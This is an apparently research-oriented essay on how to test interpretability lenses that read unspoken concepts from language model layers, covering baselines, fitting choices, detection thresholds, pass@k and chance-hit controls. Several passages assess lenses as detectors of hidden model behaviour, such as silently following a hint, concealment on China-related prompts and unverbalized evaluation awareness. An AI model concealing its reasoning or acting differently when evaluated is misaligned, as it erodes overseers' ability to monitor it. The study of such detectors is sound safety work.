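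Their picture lens succeeded on 2 to 8 of the 30 pairs, depending on the model. At the same layer, the logit lens and the tuned lens found no pairs in any of the four models, and the J-lens found none in the three models that had one. This does not establish that word lenses are worse, because Braun and colleagues chose the layer that worked well for drawing pictures. It was layer 8 of 28 in one model and the last layer in another, and we would not expect a word lens to show an intermediate concept clearly at either.

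It also helps to include a prompt on which the lens should easily succeed. For each of 16 two-step questions, Braun and colleagues wrote a second version with an extra sentence that names the object. In the model Show-o2, their lens didn't show the object at the last layer just before the answer for any question, in either version. The failure on the versions that name the object makes it more likely that the object isn't readable at that place at all, whereas the failure on the original questions alone might suggest that the model hadn't inferred the object.

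Matched prompts can also measure false alarms. A reader commenting on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes testing a J-lens on Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts in which the model silently follows a hint and matched prompts without the hint. The reader reports that the lens stayed at chance on the prompts without the hint, scoring 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). But if chance on this measure is 0.5, the whole interval lies above it, and the lens may have given a weak false signal.

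### Keeping only the questions the model can answer

The usual way to make sure a model can answer the test questions is to ask them all first and discard those it gets wrong. This is sensible, but it can remove many of the questions. For one comparison, Braun and colleagues wrote 72 two-step questions, of which BAGEL answered 35 correctly, Show-o2 30 and SenseNova-U1 39. On a separate set of 16 questions, Janus-Pro got only 6 right. With only 6 questions left, one extra hit raises the success rate by 17 percentage points.

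Two lenses on the same model are still tested on the same questions after filtering, so the comparison between them remains fair. Comparing models is harder because the filtered questions may differ. BAGEL's 35 questions and Show-o2's 30 could have none in common, since they add up to only 65 of the 72. If a lens does better on BAGEL, that may be because BAGEL's questions were easier to read. Using only the questions that both models answer correctly removes this problem but shrinks the sample again.

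The remaining questions also tend to be easy or famous, and a model is most likely to have memorized shortcuts for such questions. A high success rate on them may not carry over to questions that are hard for the model, which are often the ones a safety researcher cares about.

A model that guesses at random on two-option questions will get about half of them right. Braun and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and required a correct answer both times, because models tend to favor one position. Gurnee and colleagues set a stricter filter in an experiment where models had to name an implied concept or avoid naming it. They kept 63 items on which the model gave the concept a probability of at least 0.85 when it had to name the concept and at most 0.15 when it had to avoid it.

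The filter should cover the whole reply. If a model writes "The fourth planet is Mars, so the answer is red", the answer is correct, but Mars is no longer unspoken. Braun and colleagues drop questions when the model names the object before answering. The filter must never use the lens readout, since that would select the prompts on which the lens already works.

The discarded questions are worth keeping in a separate file. If a lens shows Mars as often when the model answers wrongly as when it answers correctly, the model may have identified Mars and then got the color wrong, or the lens may be responding to the words of the prompt without any inference by the model. Asking the model to name the fourth planet would help distinguish these cases. A report of the test should also give the number of questions before and after filtering for each model.

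### Names with several tokens or spellings

Even a short name like "Mars" may have several tokens, since many vocabularies have separate entries for a word with and without a space before it. The J-lens has one direction per token, so it has no direction for a longer word like "blackmail" if the vocabulary splits it. In a transcript about blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues found only "black" and "ext" near the top of the readout, and for photosynthesis the closest match was "phot".

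Braun and colleagues have a simple rule for their word lenses. They list all the spellings of the object's name, take the first token of each, and use whichever ranks highest:

rank of concept = lowest rank number among the first tokens of its spellings

A concept's rank is the best rank among its listed spellings, and the concept counts as found if that rank is 10 or better. For example, if "Mars" has rank 14 without a space before it and rank 6 with one, the concept's rank is 6, which is a hit. Using the best rank avoids penalizing a lens for ranking one spelling above another, but every spelling on the list adds another chance of an accidental hit. The list therefore has to be finished before the test and be the same for every lens.

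Braun and colleagues left out one of their 30 pairs because the names of its two objects began with the same token, so no word lens could have told them apart.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect of name length on 126 multihop prompts whose unspoken concepts had one to four tokens. The J-lens did well on single-token names, but its success fell sharply as names grew longer, and averaging its scores over all the tokens of a name didn't help. They also tried a template lens, which gives each whole word a direction of its own. To build it, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to a word without using it, then averaged the model's vectors at the ends of those passages. The direction for word w at a given layer is

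t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average vector for passages leading up to w and μ is the average over all words. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The formula picks out what distinguishes contexts where the model is about to say w from the rest. The template lens did about equally well at every name length.

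But the template lens builds its direction for a word from contexts where that word comes next, so it in part resembles the tuned lens, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it too sometimes jumps ahead to the answer in early layers. The template lens also ranks a much shorter list. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses for open models, includes a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with 13,174 words and phrases, among them "ice cream" and "New Zealand". Ten places make up a share of that list about 10 to 20 times as large as their share of a vocabulary of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, so a top-ten hit is correspondingly easier to get by chance. A fairer comparison would rank the same candidate names with both lenses, using each name's first token for the J-lens and leaving out names that share a first token.

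## Choosing baselines and fitting them fairly

Ranking the same names with every lens makes their scores comparable, but the tester still has to choose what to compare the new lens with. Suppose the new lens ranks the unspoken concept in its top ten on 30 of 50 prompts like the Mars one. If a simpler method also scores 30, the new lens has not improved on it. A simpler method used for comparison is called a baseline, and each of the four below tests a different explanation for the 30 hits.

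| Baseline | What it would mean if the baseline did as well |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | the new lens's matrix isn't needed |
| Tuned lens, or another learned map | a learned map helps, but this one isn't special |
| Classifier that sees only the text | the text gives the answer away |
| The same lens on an untrained model | the words come from the method or the vocabulary, not from what the layers learned |

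### Is the new map needed?

The logit lens is the first baseline to run because it has no fitted parts and so can't be fitted badly. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) uses it as a baseline for the J-lens on Minerva-7B. After the J-lens run, the study repeats the whole protocol with the identity matrix in place of Jₗ, keeping the same benchmark, layers, positions and top-k filter. Any difference between the two runs must then come from the matrix.

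Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six of their prompt sets, but only modestly on the multihop and association prompts. These are the prompts most like the Mars one, so the J-lens's new matrix added little there. When Braun and colleagues read their models at the best later token, both the logit lens and the J-lens found the object in most of the SenseNova-U1 questions.

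The logit lens works badly on some models, such as BLOOM, so it is a weak baseline there. Beating it on such a model shows that a middle layer's activations need some correction before the model's unembedding matrix can decode them, but many different corrections might work.

### Would any learned map do?

The tuned lens is the usual way to test this, but part of what it learns has nothing to do with the prompt. In early layers, its advantage over the logit lens at predicting the next token comes almost wholly from the offset bₗ, which is the same for every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the directions the two lenses assign to the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in these layers, where 1 would mean identical directions. Training had barely moved the matrix Aₗ away from the identity, so the tuned lens amounted to

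softmax(W_U norm(hₗ + bₗ))

If the offset favors commas and "the", the lens will match the model's output better on average because those tokens are common. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input in these layers. This is true of its advantage, but the whole readout still depends on hₗ.

A tester can check whether the tuned lens's offset inflates its score by scoring the lens without the offset, then the offset alone. The offset alone gives softmax(W_U norm(bₗ)), which ranks tokens the same way for every input at a given layer. If that ranking scores well, a lens can score well on this test by favoring common words.

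The tuned lens is also a weak baseline on some prompts. In the association and poetry sets, the next token at the readout position is a period or a line break, and the tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts. It is trained to predict that token, so it is unlikely to show a concept such as "fame". Outperforming it on these prompts doesn't show that the J-lens is better than other ways of fitting a matrix.

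A closer competitor is plain linear regression, which predicts the final vector from the middle one. Yan and colleagues connect the J-lens to the best linear readout through a result related to Stein's lemma. In the simplest case, the final vector f(h) depends only on the middle vector h at the same position, and the entries of h follow a joint normal distribution. Then

E[ ∂f/∂h ] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

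The left side is an average Jacobian, and the right side is the matrix that least-squares regression finds. Under these conditions the two methods should agree, given enough data. But real vectors are not normally distributed, and the J-lens also includes effects on later positions.

The two maps often disagree. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted both to English text on the model Qwen3.5-9B, using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. At the four layers they tested, the two maps ranked different tokens first on 92, 62, 49 and 49 percent of 80 prompts. The choice of map therefore matters, but to find out which is better, a tester would have to run both on prompts with known concepts.

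### Does the method produce words by itself?

A lens always returns a ranked list, even for a model that has learned nothing. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) is not about lenses, but it describes how to build such a model. The method keeps the trained input embedding, which turns each token into its first vector, and the trained final normalization. It replaces everything inside the layers with random numbers. In one version, the matrix entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, the default for the architectures in that study.

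For a lens test, the tester should also keep the trained unembedding matrix, since a random one would make the readout meaningless regardless of what the layers compute. Any fitted lens also has to be refitted, because the old Jₗ was fitted to the original layers.

"Mars" could still rank fairly high on this model, because the trained embeddings of "planet" and "Mars" may be similar and random attention can carry some of the vector at "planet" to the position of "is". If "Mars" ranks as high there as in the trained model, the lens is probably responding to related words in the prompt. Randomizing the embeddings too would make the control too easy to pass, since nearly every lens would return noise.

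### Does the text give the answer away?

Anyone who knows the planets can work out Mars from the Mars prompt, so a good text classifier could name it every time. This wouldn't count against the lens, which is used here to show whether this particular model computes Mars. The text-only baseline matters more when the lens is used to detect something hidden. If a classifier that sees only the transcript can predict the hidden behavior equally well, there is little reason to look inside the model.

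A reader of Neel Nanda's review tested whether a J-lens can detect a model silently following a hint, and compared the lens with a text-only baseline. The baseline was a classifier using TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones. The reader preregistered the test, setting in advance the margin by which the lens had to beat the baseline.

On held-out data, the lens scored 0.746 and the word counts 0.690, a gap of 0.056 that was smaller than the margin. The reader doesn't name the metric, but the numbers look like AUC, a standard score for detectors. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random case with the hidden behavior higher than a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. If the scores are AUC, word counts alone achieve more than three quarters of the lens's improvement over guessing. The reader concludes that the lens has no proven advantage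 over reading the transcript.

For the control, the reader used the same questions without the hint but kept the labels from the hinted versions. The lens scored 0.591 on this control, which is slightly better than chance if the metric is AUC, even though there was no hint to follow. This weak signal may come from the questions themselves. For instance, a model may follow hints more often on hard questions, and the readout may reflect difficulty.

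Another of the reader's results is more favorable to the lens. The lens scored 0.620 when the reader removed the model's written reasoning from the transcripts, compared with 0.59 when the reader removed random passages of the same length. Other detectors that the reader had trained for the task gave the same output every time. A lens should be most useful when the written reasoning is removed, because the text then contains fewer clues. But the reader doesn't report the word counts' score on the shortened transcripts, which the lens would have to beat.

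A text classifier can miss a confound that matched prompts would reveal. *a topic detector not a lie detector* describes a measure meant to detect concealment on prompts that touch a model's guidelines on China. Prompts about China that had nothing to do with the guidelines produced 89 percent of the signal. The word "Taiwan" in the prompt didn't explain this, since its AUC was 0.513, close to chance. The measure seems to have responded to the general topic, so the most useful control prompts would be harmless ones on the same topic.

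Linear probes, which learn a single concept from labeled vectors, are more useful as a reference for depth.

### Fitting choices that can change the result

People fit J-lenses in different ways. For Qwen3-8B, *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* offers a lens fitted on 1,000 web texts, skipping the first 16 tokens of each and measuring effects on the final layer. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a lens for the same model fitted on 24 texts of step-by-step reasoning. The lenses in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* were fitted on 25 texts, skipping 4 tokens and measuring effects on the next-to-last layer. If two such lenses gave different results, we couldn't attribute the difference to any one fitting choice.

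**Number of texts.** Gurnee et al. fitted the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with between 1 and 1,000 sequences. With only 10, it beat both baselines, and more data brought only modest improvements. This matters because fitting is slow. He et al. needed about 11 hours on one A40 graphics processor to fit a single J-lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts, and they estimate about 110 hours for 1,000. According to *U-Space*, Anthropic's code suggests roughly 100 texts.

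Ten sequences of 128 tokens contain only 1,280 tokens, whereas the original tuned-lens recipe used about 65 million. Braun and colleagues fitted both lenses on the same 200 passages. This may favor the J-lens, because each passage yields a matrix of derivatives, while the tuned lens must learn millions of parameters from prediction errors. It would be fairer to give each lens more data until its score stops improving, and to report how much each one used.

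Skipping early tokens made no meaningful difference for Gurnee and colleagues, but it improved the J-lens's early-layer ranks about twentyfold in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*. A result on one model is therefore a poor guide to whether this setting matters on another. Including the last token of each text when fitting the J-lens pulls it toward the logit lens. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* explains that no later positions follow this token, so its Jacobian contains only the effect on its own position, which is close to the identity.

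**Target layer.** For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the next-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts. They suggest the last layer may be specialized for adjusting next-token probabilities. Moving the target much further back can change the lens more. *JLD* (2026) applies a Jacobian lens to a model that processes images and measures the similarity of two fitted lenses on a scale where 1 means they pick out the same set of directions. A lens fitted on 10 images scored 0.877 against one fitted on 100. Measuring effects on the next layer instead of the final output lowered the similarity to 0.510.

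The Jacobians from individual texts also have to be combined, and a few can be extreme enough to distort an average. Taking the median of each matrix entry would limit their influence. Gurnee and colleagues tried five methods, each with the mean and the median, and found fairly consistent results. The mean with the next-to-last layer as target was slightly better at finding concepts. Holding the attention pattern fixed while computing the derivatives could increase the effect of ablation, which removes a direction to see how the output changes. The best method may therefore depend on whether the tester wants a good word list or a direction the model uses in its computation.

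**Output bias.** Some lenses give certain words high scores whatever the input. The tuned lens's offset can cause this. A lens that always scores "dog" above other words would do very well on pictures of dogs. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compares the scores of "dog" and "cat" on six images of dogs and six of cats, which would expose such a bias. The Mars and Earth prompts can serve the same purpose for a language model. If the tester corrects one lens for a bias toward common words, the others need the same correction.

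Fitting errors can be hard to notice. The person who fitted the Olmo lenses made four wrong attempts, all of which gave plausible numbers. In one, the code took the vector entering a layer instead of the one leaving it. The resulting matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a published lens, so the difference could have been mistaken for noise. Only the comparison with the published lens revealed the errors, so anyone writing their own code should first reproduce an existing lens with the same settings.

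### The language of the fitting texts

He et al. changed only the corpus used to fit the lens. They fitted one J-lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then applied both to the same vectors, taken at the last token of each of 80 prompts. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens ranked "London" first at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, while the Chinese-fitted lens ranked the Chinese word for London first.

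Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language might also disagree. To measure this, He and colleagues fitted two lenses per language on Ministral-3-8B, using texts that didn't overlap.

| J-lenses compared | Prompts with different top tokens, range over four layers |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese | 64–100% |
| Ministral-3-8B, English and English | 1–8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, Chinese and Chinese | 2–10% |
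| Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese | 51–80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and German | 29–80% |

On Ministral, the language of the corpus clearly mattered far more than the choice of texts within it. Qwen had only one fit per language, which doesn't allow the same comparison, but tripling the number of texts left its disagreement rates about the same. The German comparison shows that the effect doesn't depend on a different script.

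Lenses with different top tokens may still have detected the same concept. Sparse Readout Prism is designed to check this. It represents each token's row in the unembedding matrix as a sum of features shared with other tokens, then finds the feature that contributes most to the score of each lens's top token. It learns the features separately from any lens, so they don't depend on the texts used to fit the lenses. The feature that contributed most was the same for "London" and its Chinese equivalent.

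The English and Chinese lenses for Qwen had the same main feature on 75 percent of prompts at layer 26, but on only 26 percent at layer 21. Their top tokens differed on 51 percent of prompts at layer 26, and translation can explain much of that disagreement. At layer 21, the lenses seem to differ in content too. The corpus may therefore matter most in the earlier layers, where new lenses are supposed to improve most on old ones.

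Gurnee and colleagues took English words in readouts of a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was working in English. But the words' language alone can't establish this, as He and colleagues show. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the top tokens were mostly in Latin script with the English-fitted lens and mostly in Chinese with the other lens, though this split was less frequent when each lens was fitted on 300 texts.

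For the Mars prompt, a lens fitted on Chinese text might rank the Chinese word for Mars first and "Mars" much lower, so a test that accepts only "Mars" would record a miss. All fitted lenses in a comparison should therefore use the same fitting texts, and on a multilingual model the list of accepted spellings may need to include translations. For example, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* looks for 15 English and 35 Chinese words related to falsehood in its Qwen readouts.

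### Equal tuning and separate test prompts

Even when two lenses use the same texts, a comparison can favor the one that was tried in more versions. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* uses one standard set of rules for the R-lens on most of its models. For two mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks, it tried several versions of the rules and kept the one that gave the best readouts. The J-lens for those models has its standard form. If the R-lens does better on them, the extra attempts could be part of the reason. A third mixture-of-experts model has the standard R-lens, so the comparison there is fairer.

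The same problem arises when a tester chooses among layers or word lists. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests 22 ways of turning J-lens readouts into a detector. It averages each over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from Gurnee and colleagues' work, so the correct answers can't influence the choice of layers. But the detector that scores best of the 22 will usually score lower on new data, even if all 22 are equally good.

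The tester should divide the prompts into a tuning set and a test set before trying any lens. With 120 questions, for example, 40 could go to tuning and 80 to testing. Matched prompts, such as those about Mars and Earth, should stay in the same set, and neither set should overlap with the fitting texts. Every lens should get the same number of attempts on the tuning prompts. If the tester tries five recipes for the J-lens, they should also try five for the tuned lens, perhaps varying the amount of data or removing the offset. The logit lens has nothing to fit, but it should get the same choice of layers and the same corrections for common words. The tester then chooses one version of each lens and runs it once on the test prompts. If they change a setting after seeing those scores, they need new test prompts.

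## Setting the threshold for a detection

Running the lens on the test prompts gives each unspoken concept a rank at each layer. To count how many concepts the lens detected, the tester needs a cutoff rank. If "Mars" ranks 12th at its best layer, it counts as a detection under a top-fifteen rule but not under a top-ten rule. Testers have used cutoffs from 1 to 100, and the choice can change which of two lenses detects more concepts.

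### Four ways to call a concept detected

**Top k.** The most common rule requires the concept to be among the top k tokens of the readout. Gurnee and colleagues used the top 10 in their paired-question experiment. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which studies why models ignore evidence on web pages they have retrieved, used the top 15, and *Silent Dissent* used the top 100. In practice, k is the number of words a person would have to read to be sure of seeing a detected concept. The drawback is that two concepts with nearly the same rank can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. For example, *The Jacobian lens* applies a J-lens to a French prompt that means "The season after summer is", and at their best layers "autumn" reaches rank 9 and "summer" rank 12. With k = 10, the lens has detected autumn but not summer.

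Sometimes the software sets k without the user noticing. In a J-lens demo on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of models, Qwen is told not to think about ocean creatures, and none appear in the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues had found that models often fail to suppress a concept on request. When a reader of Anthropic's summary pointed out the conflict, the demo's maker replied that the site shows at most the top 8 tokens per layer and position. An ocean creature at rank 9 would therefore not have appeared. The maker also mentioned the different model and prompts, so the cutoff may not explain the conflict.

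**Rank.** A tester can also record the token's rank and summarize it over many prompts, for example by its median. This avoids a sharp cutoff, but the rank still depends on how other tokens score. If "Martian", "mars" and the Chinese word for Mars all move above "Mars", the rank of "Mars" gets worse even though the readout is now more clearly about Mars.

**Probability.** Softmax gives every token a probability, so we could count a concept as detected when its token gets at least 5 percent. On the French prompt, the model's final output gives "automne" (autumn) 2.3 percent and ranks it fourth, so this rule would exclude a token that a top-five rule would count. Probabilities are also hard to compare between lenses, because one lens may spread its probability over many more tokens than another. A lens that ranks Mars first with 1 percent could well be a better detector than one that ranks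 it fifth with 6 percent.

**Score along one direction.** The tester can ignore the rest of the vocabulary and measure how far the vector points along the direction for a single token. *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?* (2026) does this for a model that takes sound as input. Its score for "dog" is

s = √d × cosine(h̃, v)

where h̃ is the middle vector after the lens's map, v is the row for "dog" in the unembedding matrix, and d is the number of entries in the vector. Because a cosine ignores length, a token with an unusually long row gets no advantage.

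A score like this has no natural cutoff, since a cosine of 0.1 may be high for one token and ordinary for another. The audio study therefore compares recordings of dogs with other recordings and reports the AUC, which needs no threshold. *Retrieved but Not Read* makes a similar comparison with text, measuring how much a football club's score rises when the researchers add a web page that names the club.

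The way a tester turns a readout into a score can matter as much as the lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used a J-lens to predict whether a model would output a particular marker. With a score taken from Anthropic's work, the median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, hardly better than guessing, so someone who tried only that score might have concluded that the lens showed almost nothing. With a difference score based on a longer word list, the median was 0.717. On the BBH benchmark, the AUC rose from 0.542 to 0.777, and the two 95 percent confidence intervals are far apart.

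### Pass@k and the area under its curve

Gurnee and colleagues compare lenses by pass@k, the share of intermediate concepts that reach the top k tokens at any layer. Only a concept's best rank over the layers matters:

pass@k = (number of concepts with best rank ≤ k) / (number of concepts)

They compute pass@k for a range of values of k, plot it against log k, and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. On a log scale, the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. This suits how people use readouts, because the difference between ranks 1 and 10 matters a great deal, while the difference between ranks 501 and 510 hardly matters.

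The area has a simple formula if k runs continuously from 1 to some maximum K. Take one concept with best rank r. It counts as missed while k is below r and as found from r onward. The horizontal axis runs from log 1, which is 0, to log K, and the concept counts as found over the stretch from log r to log K. The area is therefore log K − log r. Dividing by log K, the full length of the axis, gives

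1 − log r / log K

With K = 1000, a concept contributes 1 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 10, 1/3 at rank 100, and 0 at rank 1000 or worse. The lens's area is the average of these contributions over all concepts.

Suppose two lenses are tested on the same four concepts. Lens A ranks two of them first and the other two very low. Lens B never ranks a concept first but ranks all four fairly close to the top.

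| | Lens A | Lens B |
|---|---|---|
| Best ranks | 1, 1, 1000, 1000 | 10, 10, 10, 100 |
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| pass@10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Area with K = 1000 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Area with K = 100 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Median rank (lower is better) | 500.5 | 10 |
| Harmonic mean rank (lower is better) | 2.0 | 12.9 |

Lens A scores higher at k = 1 and lens B at k = 10. With K = 1000, lens B also has the larger area, (2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 4 = 0.58. With K = 100, the same ranks give lens A the larger area, so a tester who chooses K after seeing the ranks can choose which lens scores higher.

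The harmonic mean rank is the number of concepts divided by the sum of 1/r, where r is each concept's rank. Nanda and his colleagues used it in their replication on Qwen, described in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. Rank 1 adds 1 to the sum and rank 10 adds only 0.1, so the result depends mostly on how often a lens ranks a concept first, and lens A does better on this measure. The area averages the logarithms of the ranks, so a lens loses less when it ranks a concept close to first.

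Which summary is best depends on how the lens's output will be used. Lens A is more useful for a person who will glance at the top word or two. Lens B is better for a program that searches the top hundred tokens for warning signs, because it ranks all four concepts among them.

### Recovery on the six prompt sets

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens had the largest area on all six of Gurnee and colleagues' prompt sets, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. *The Jacobian lens* reports areas for the J-lens and the logit lens on the same six sets, run on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model.

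| Prompt set | J-lens's lead over the logit lens on Claude | J-lens area on Qwen | Logit lens area on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | modest | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Association | modest | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Multilingual | substantial | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Order of operations | substantial | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Poetry | substantial | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Typo | substantial | 0.781 | 0.432 |

The J-lens beat the logit lens everywhere on both models, but by different amounts. On multihop prompts, its lead was modest on Claude, while on Qwen its area was twice the logit lens's. On poetry, its lead was substantial on Claude but tiny on Qwen, where neither lens found much. The two runs support the claim that the J-lens recovers more concepts than the logit lens on these prompts, but they don't give a stable estimate of how many more.

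It is also hard to tell from the area under a pass@k curve how highly the lens ranked each concept. If K is 1000, the J-lens's area of 0.53 on multihop prompts could mean that it ranked about half of the concepts first and never found the rest, or that it ranked every concept about 26th. The curve itself would distinguish these cases.

The area uses only the best rank over all layers, so a concept that ranks first only at layer 2 contributes as much as one that ranks first only at layer 20. A higher area therefore can't show that concepts become readable earlier and at more layers, although *The Jacobian lens* interprets it that way. A claim about depth needs a separate measure.

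### Counting a hit at any layer

Gurnee and colleagues generally report on 25 evenly spaced layers, and they count a hit at any one of them as a detection. This rule is reasonable when nobody knows where the model computes the concept, but it treats a word that appears at only one layer the same as one that persists across twenty.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, the post that introduced the R-lens, instead computes pass@10 at each layer and averages over layers. Suppose one lens has Mars in its top ten at 20 of 25 layers and another at only 2. The any-layer rule scores them equally, while the average gives them 0.80 and 0.08. But the average also penalizes a lens at layers where the model has not yet inferred Mars and no lens should show it.

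Yan and colleagues count layer-position pairs, a measure that has no fixed maximum and can grow with the length of the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, the J-lens averaged 40.07 pairs on multilingual prompts and 4.70 on association prompts, but these averages don't show on how many prompts it found the concept at all. They also fitted the J-lens only on the 20 percent of position pairs where a change at one position has the strongest effect on the other. This raised the average count over the six sets from 18.71 to 22.14, although the count on multihop prompts fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35. The overall increase may mean that the new version finds more concepts, or that it shows the same concepts in more places.

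Top-ten scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies use the same rule about layers and positions.

### How many hits would chance produce?

Even a lens that ranked tokens at random would score some hits. Suppose that the vocabulary has V tokens, the tester accepts m words for the concept, and the test covers L layers. At a single layer, the chance that an accepted word lands in the top k is about mk/V. If the layers were independent, the chance of a hit at one or more of them would be

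1 − (1 − mk/V)^L

For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 25 layers, this gives:

| Top k | Accepted words | Positions searched | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 8% |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 15% |
| 1000 | 1 | 1 | 15% |

With one word, one position and k = 10, chance hardly matters. At k = 1000, a lens that detects nothing would appear to find about one concept in seven. At k = 100, accepting any of five words raises the false-detection rate almost fivefold. Searching ten positions instead raises it about ninefold, to roughly the rate for one word and one position at k = 1000.

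Chance hits also keep the area above zero. With these settings and K = 1000, the random lens would have an area of about 0.02. If the settings for Qwen3.5-0.8B were similar, the poetry areas of 0.039 and 0.031 may reflect little more than chance hits.

The formula is only a starting point, because real lenses don't rank tokens at random. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, so neighboring readouts resemble each other. This means 25 layers give fewer than 25 independent chances of a false detection, so the formula overestimates the risk in this respect.

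But testers don't choose their targets at random either. They choose words such as "dog", "small" and "restaurant", while much of a vocabulary consists of word fragments, rare names and other scripts. Lenses tend to favor common words. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found this on GPT-2 small, where the last step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, usually more for common tokens. Another reader of Anthropic's summary found that removing this amount moved rarer and more specific words to the top.

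Nanda notes that a top-k rule may also favor tokens with longer rows in the unembedding matrix, because their scores vary more and the rule selects extreme scores. He suspects this could partly explain why English words show up in readouts of prompts in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues found that in their template lens, a small set of words appeared near the top on a large share of transcripts where they had no apparent relevance. If one of these words were a target, the lens would seem to detect it almost everywhere.

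Chance rates can also differ between lenses. In early layers, the J-lens often fills its top ranks with fragments such as "euw" and "zinho", which leaves little room for ordinary words to appear by accident. The R-lens produces far fewer of these fragments, and the J++ lens filters spurious tokens out of the finished list. Both changes make room for wrong words as well as the right one, so comparing these lenses with the J-lens at the same k could overstate their advantage.

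### The shuffled-target control

The tester can measure the chance rate by scoring each prompt against the other prompts' targets and counting any hit as false. For the Mars prompt, this means looking for "fame" or "restaurant" in the same readouts, with the same rules about layers, positions and spellings. With 50 prompts, this gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 wrong pairs, which the tester can score without running the model again.

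This control accounts for common words because it pairs each target with its own prompt once and with wrong prompts 49 times. If "small" gets hits only because it is common, it will also get them on wrong prompts. A lens that returns the same filler for every prompt, as the cut-down J-lens does on GPT-2, would do no better with the right targets than with the wrong ones.

Here is an invented result for two lenses at k = 100 on 50 prompts.

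| | Old lens | New lens |
|---|---|---|
| Hits with the right targets | 30 of 50 (60%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Hits with shuffled targets | 4% | 24% |
| Estimated share truly detected | 58% | 58% |

The last row assumes that the lens truly detects a share D of the concepts and that the rest still produce hits at the shuffled rate F. The observed rate H is then D + (1 − D)F, so

D = (H − F) / (1 − F)

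For the new lens, this is (0.68 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.58. We would expect its four extra hits given its higher rate of false hits.

The tester can also use the control to set the threshold. On the tuning prompts, they find the largest k for each lens that gives hits on no more than 5 percent of the wrong pairs, then use that k on the test prompts. One lens might get k = 150 and the other k = 20, but both get the same rate of false alarms, which is what matters to someone who has to act on a detection.

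The choice of wrong targets affects what the control measures. Looking for "restaurant" on the Mars prompt mostly tests for a general bias toward common words. Looking for "Earth" or "Venus" is stricter, because a lens that just lists planets will fail it. Both rates are worth reporting. The tester should leave out pairs in which the wrong target is actually correct, as when both prompts are about Mars, and pairs in which the wrong target appears in the prompt or the answer.

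*Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how a model's unembedding matrix develops during training, uses a more careful version. It trains classifiers to recognize categories of words, then repeats the procedure with shuffled labels. It exchanges labels only between tokens that are alike in frequency, length and several other respects, so a classifier that relies on those properties will do equally well on the shuffled labels. Another control replaces the category with random tokens matched in the same ways. A lens tester could likewise exchange "dog" only with targets about as common as "dog".

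The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. *Learning to Read Out* uses 20 shuffles per category, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and a category reaches it only if the real labels give a better result than all 20 shuffled sets. For a lens, one shuffle would reassign the targets of all the prompts at once, and a p-value of 0.01 would take at least 99 shuffles. Even a p-value that low would show only that the hits depend on the prompt, so a lens that finds few concepts could still pass.

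### Reporting the whole curve

A tester can check whether a finding depends on the cutoff, k, by repeating the count at several values. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2* does this for CODI, a model that reasons in a series of hidden vectors instead of writing its reasoning out. The blogger had applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to these vectors and found the final answer most often at steps 2 and 4. When they varied k from 1 to 10, the peaks stayed at those steps with every version of the tuned lens they tried.

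This is good evidence that the choice of k didn't create the pattern, at least for small k. On a log scale, the range from 1 to 10 is only a third of the range from 1 to 1000. The sweep also can't rule out chance hits. The answers to arithmetic problems are often small numbers, and steps 2 and 4 might produce more numbers of every kind. Looking for the answers to other problems at each step would test this. If the same peaks appeared with those answers, the original peaks would not show that CODI stores its answer at those steps.

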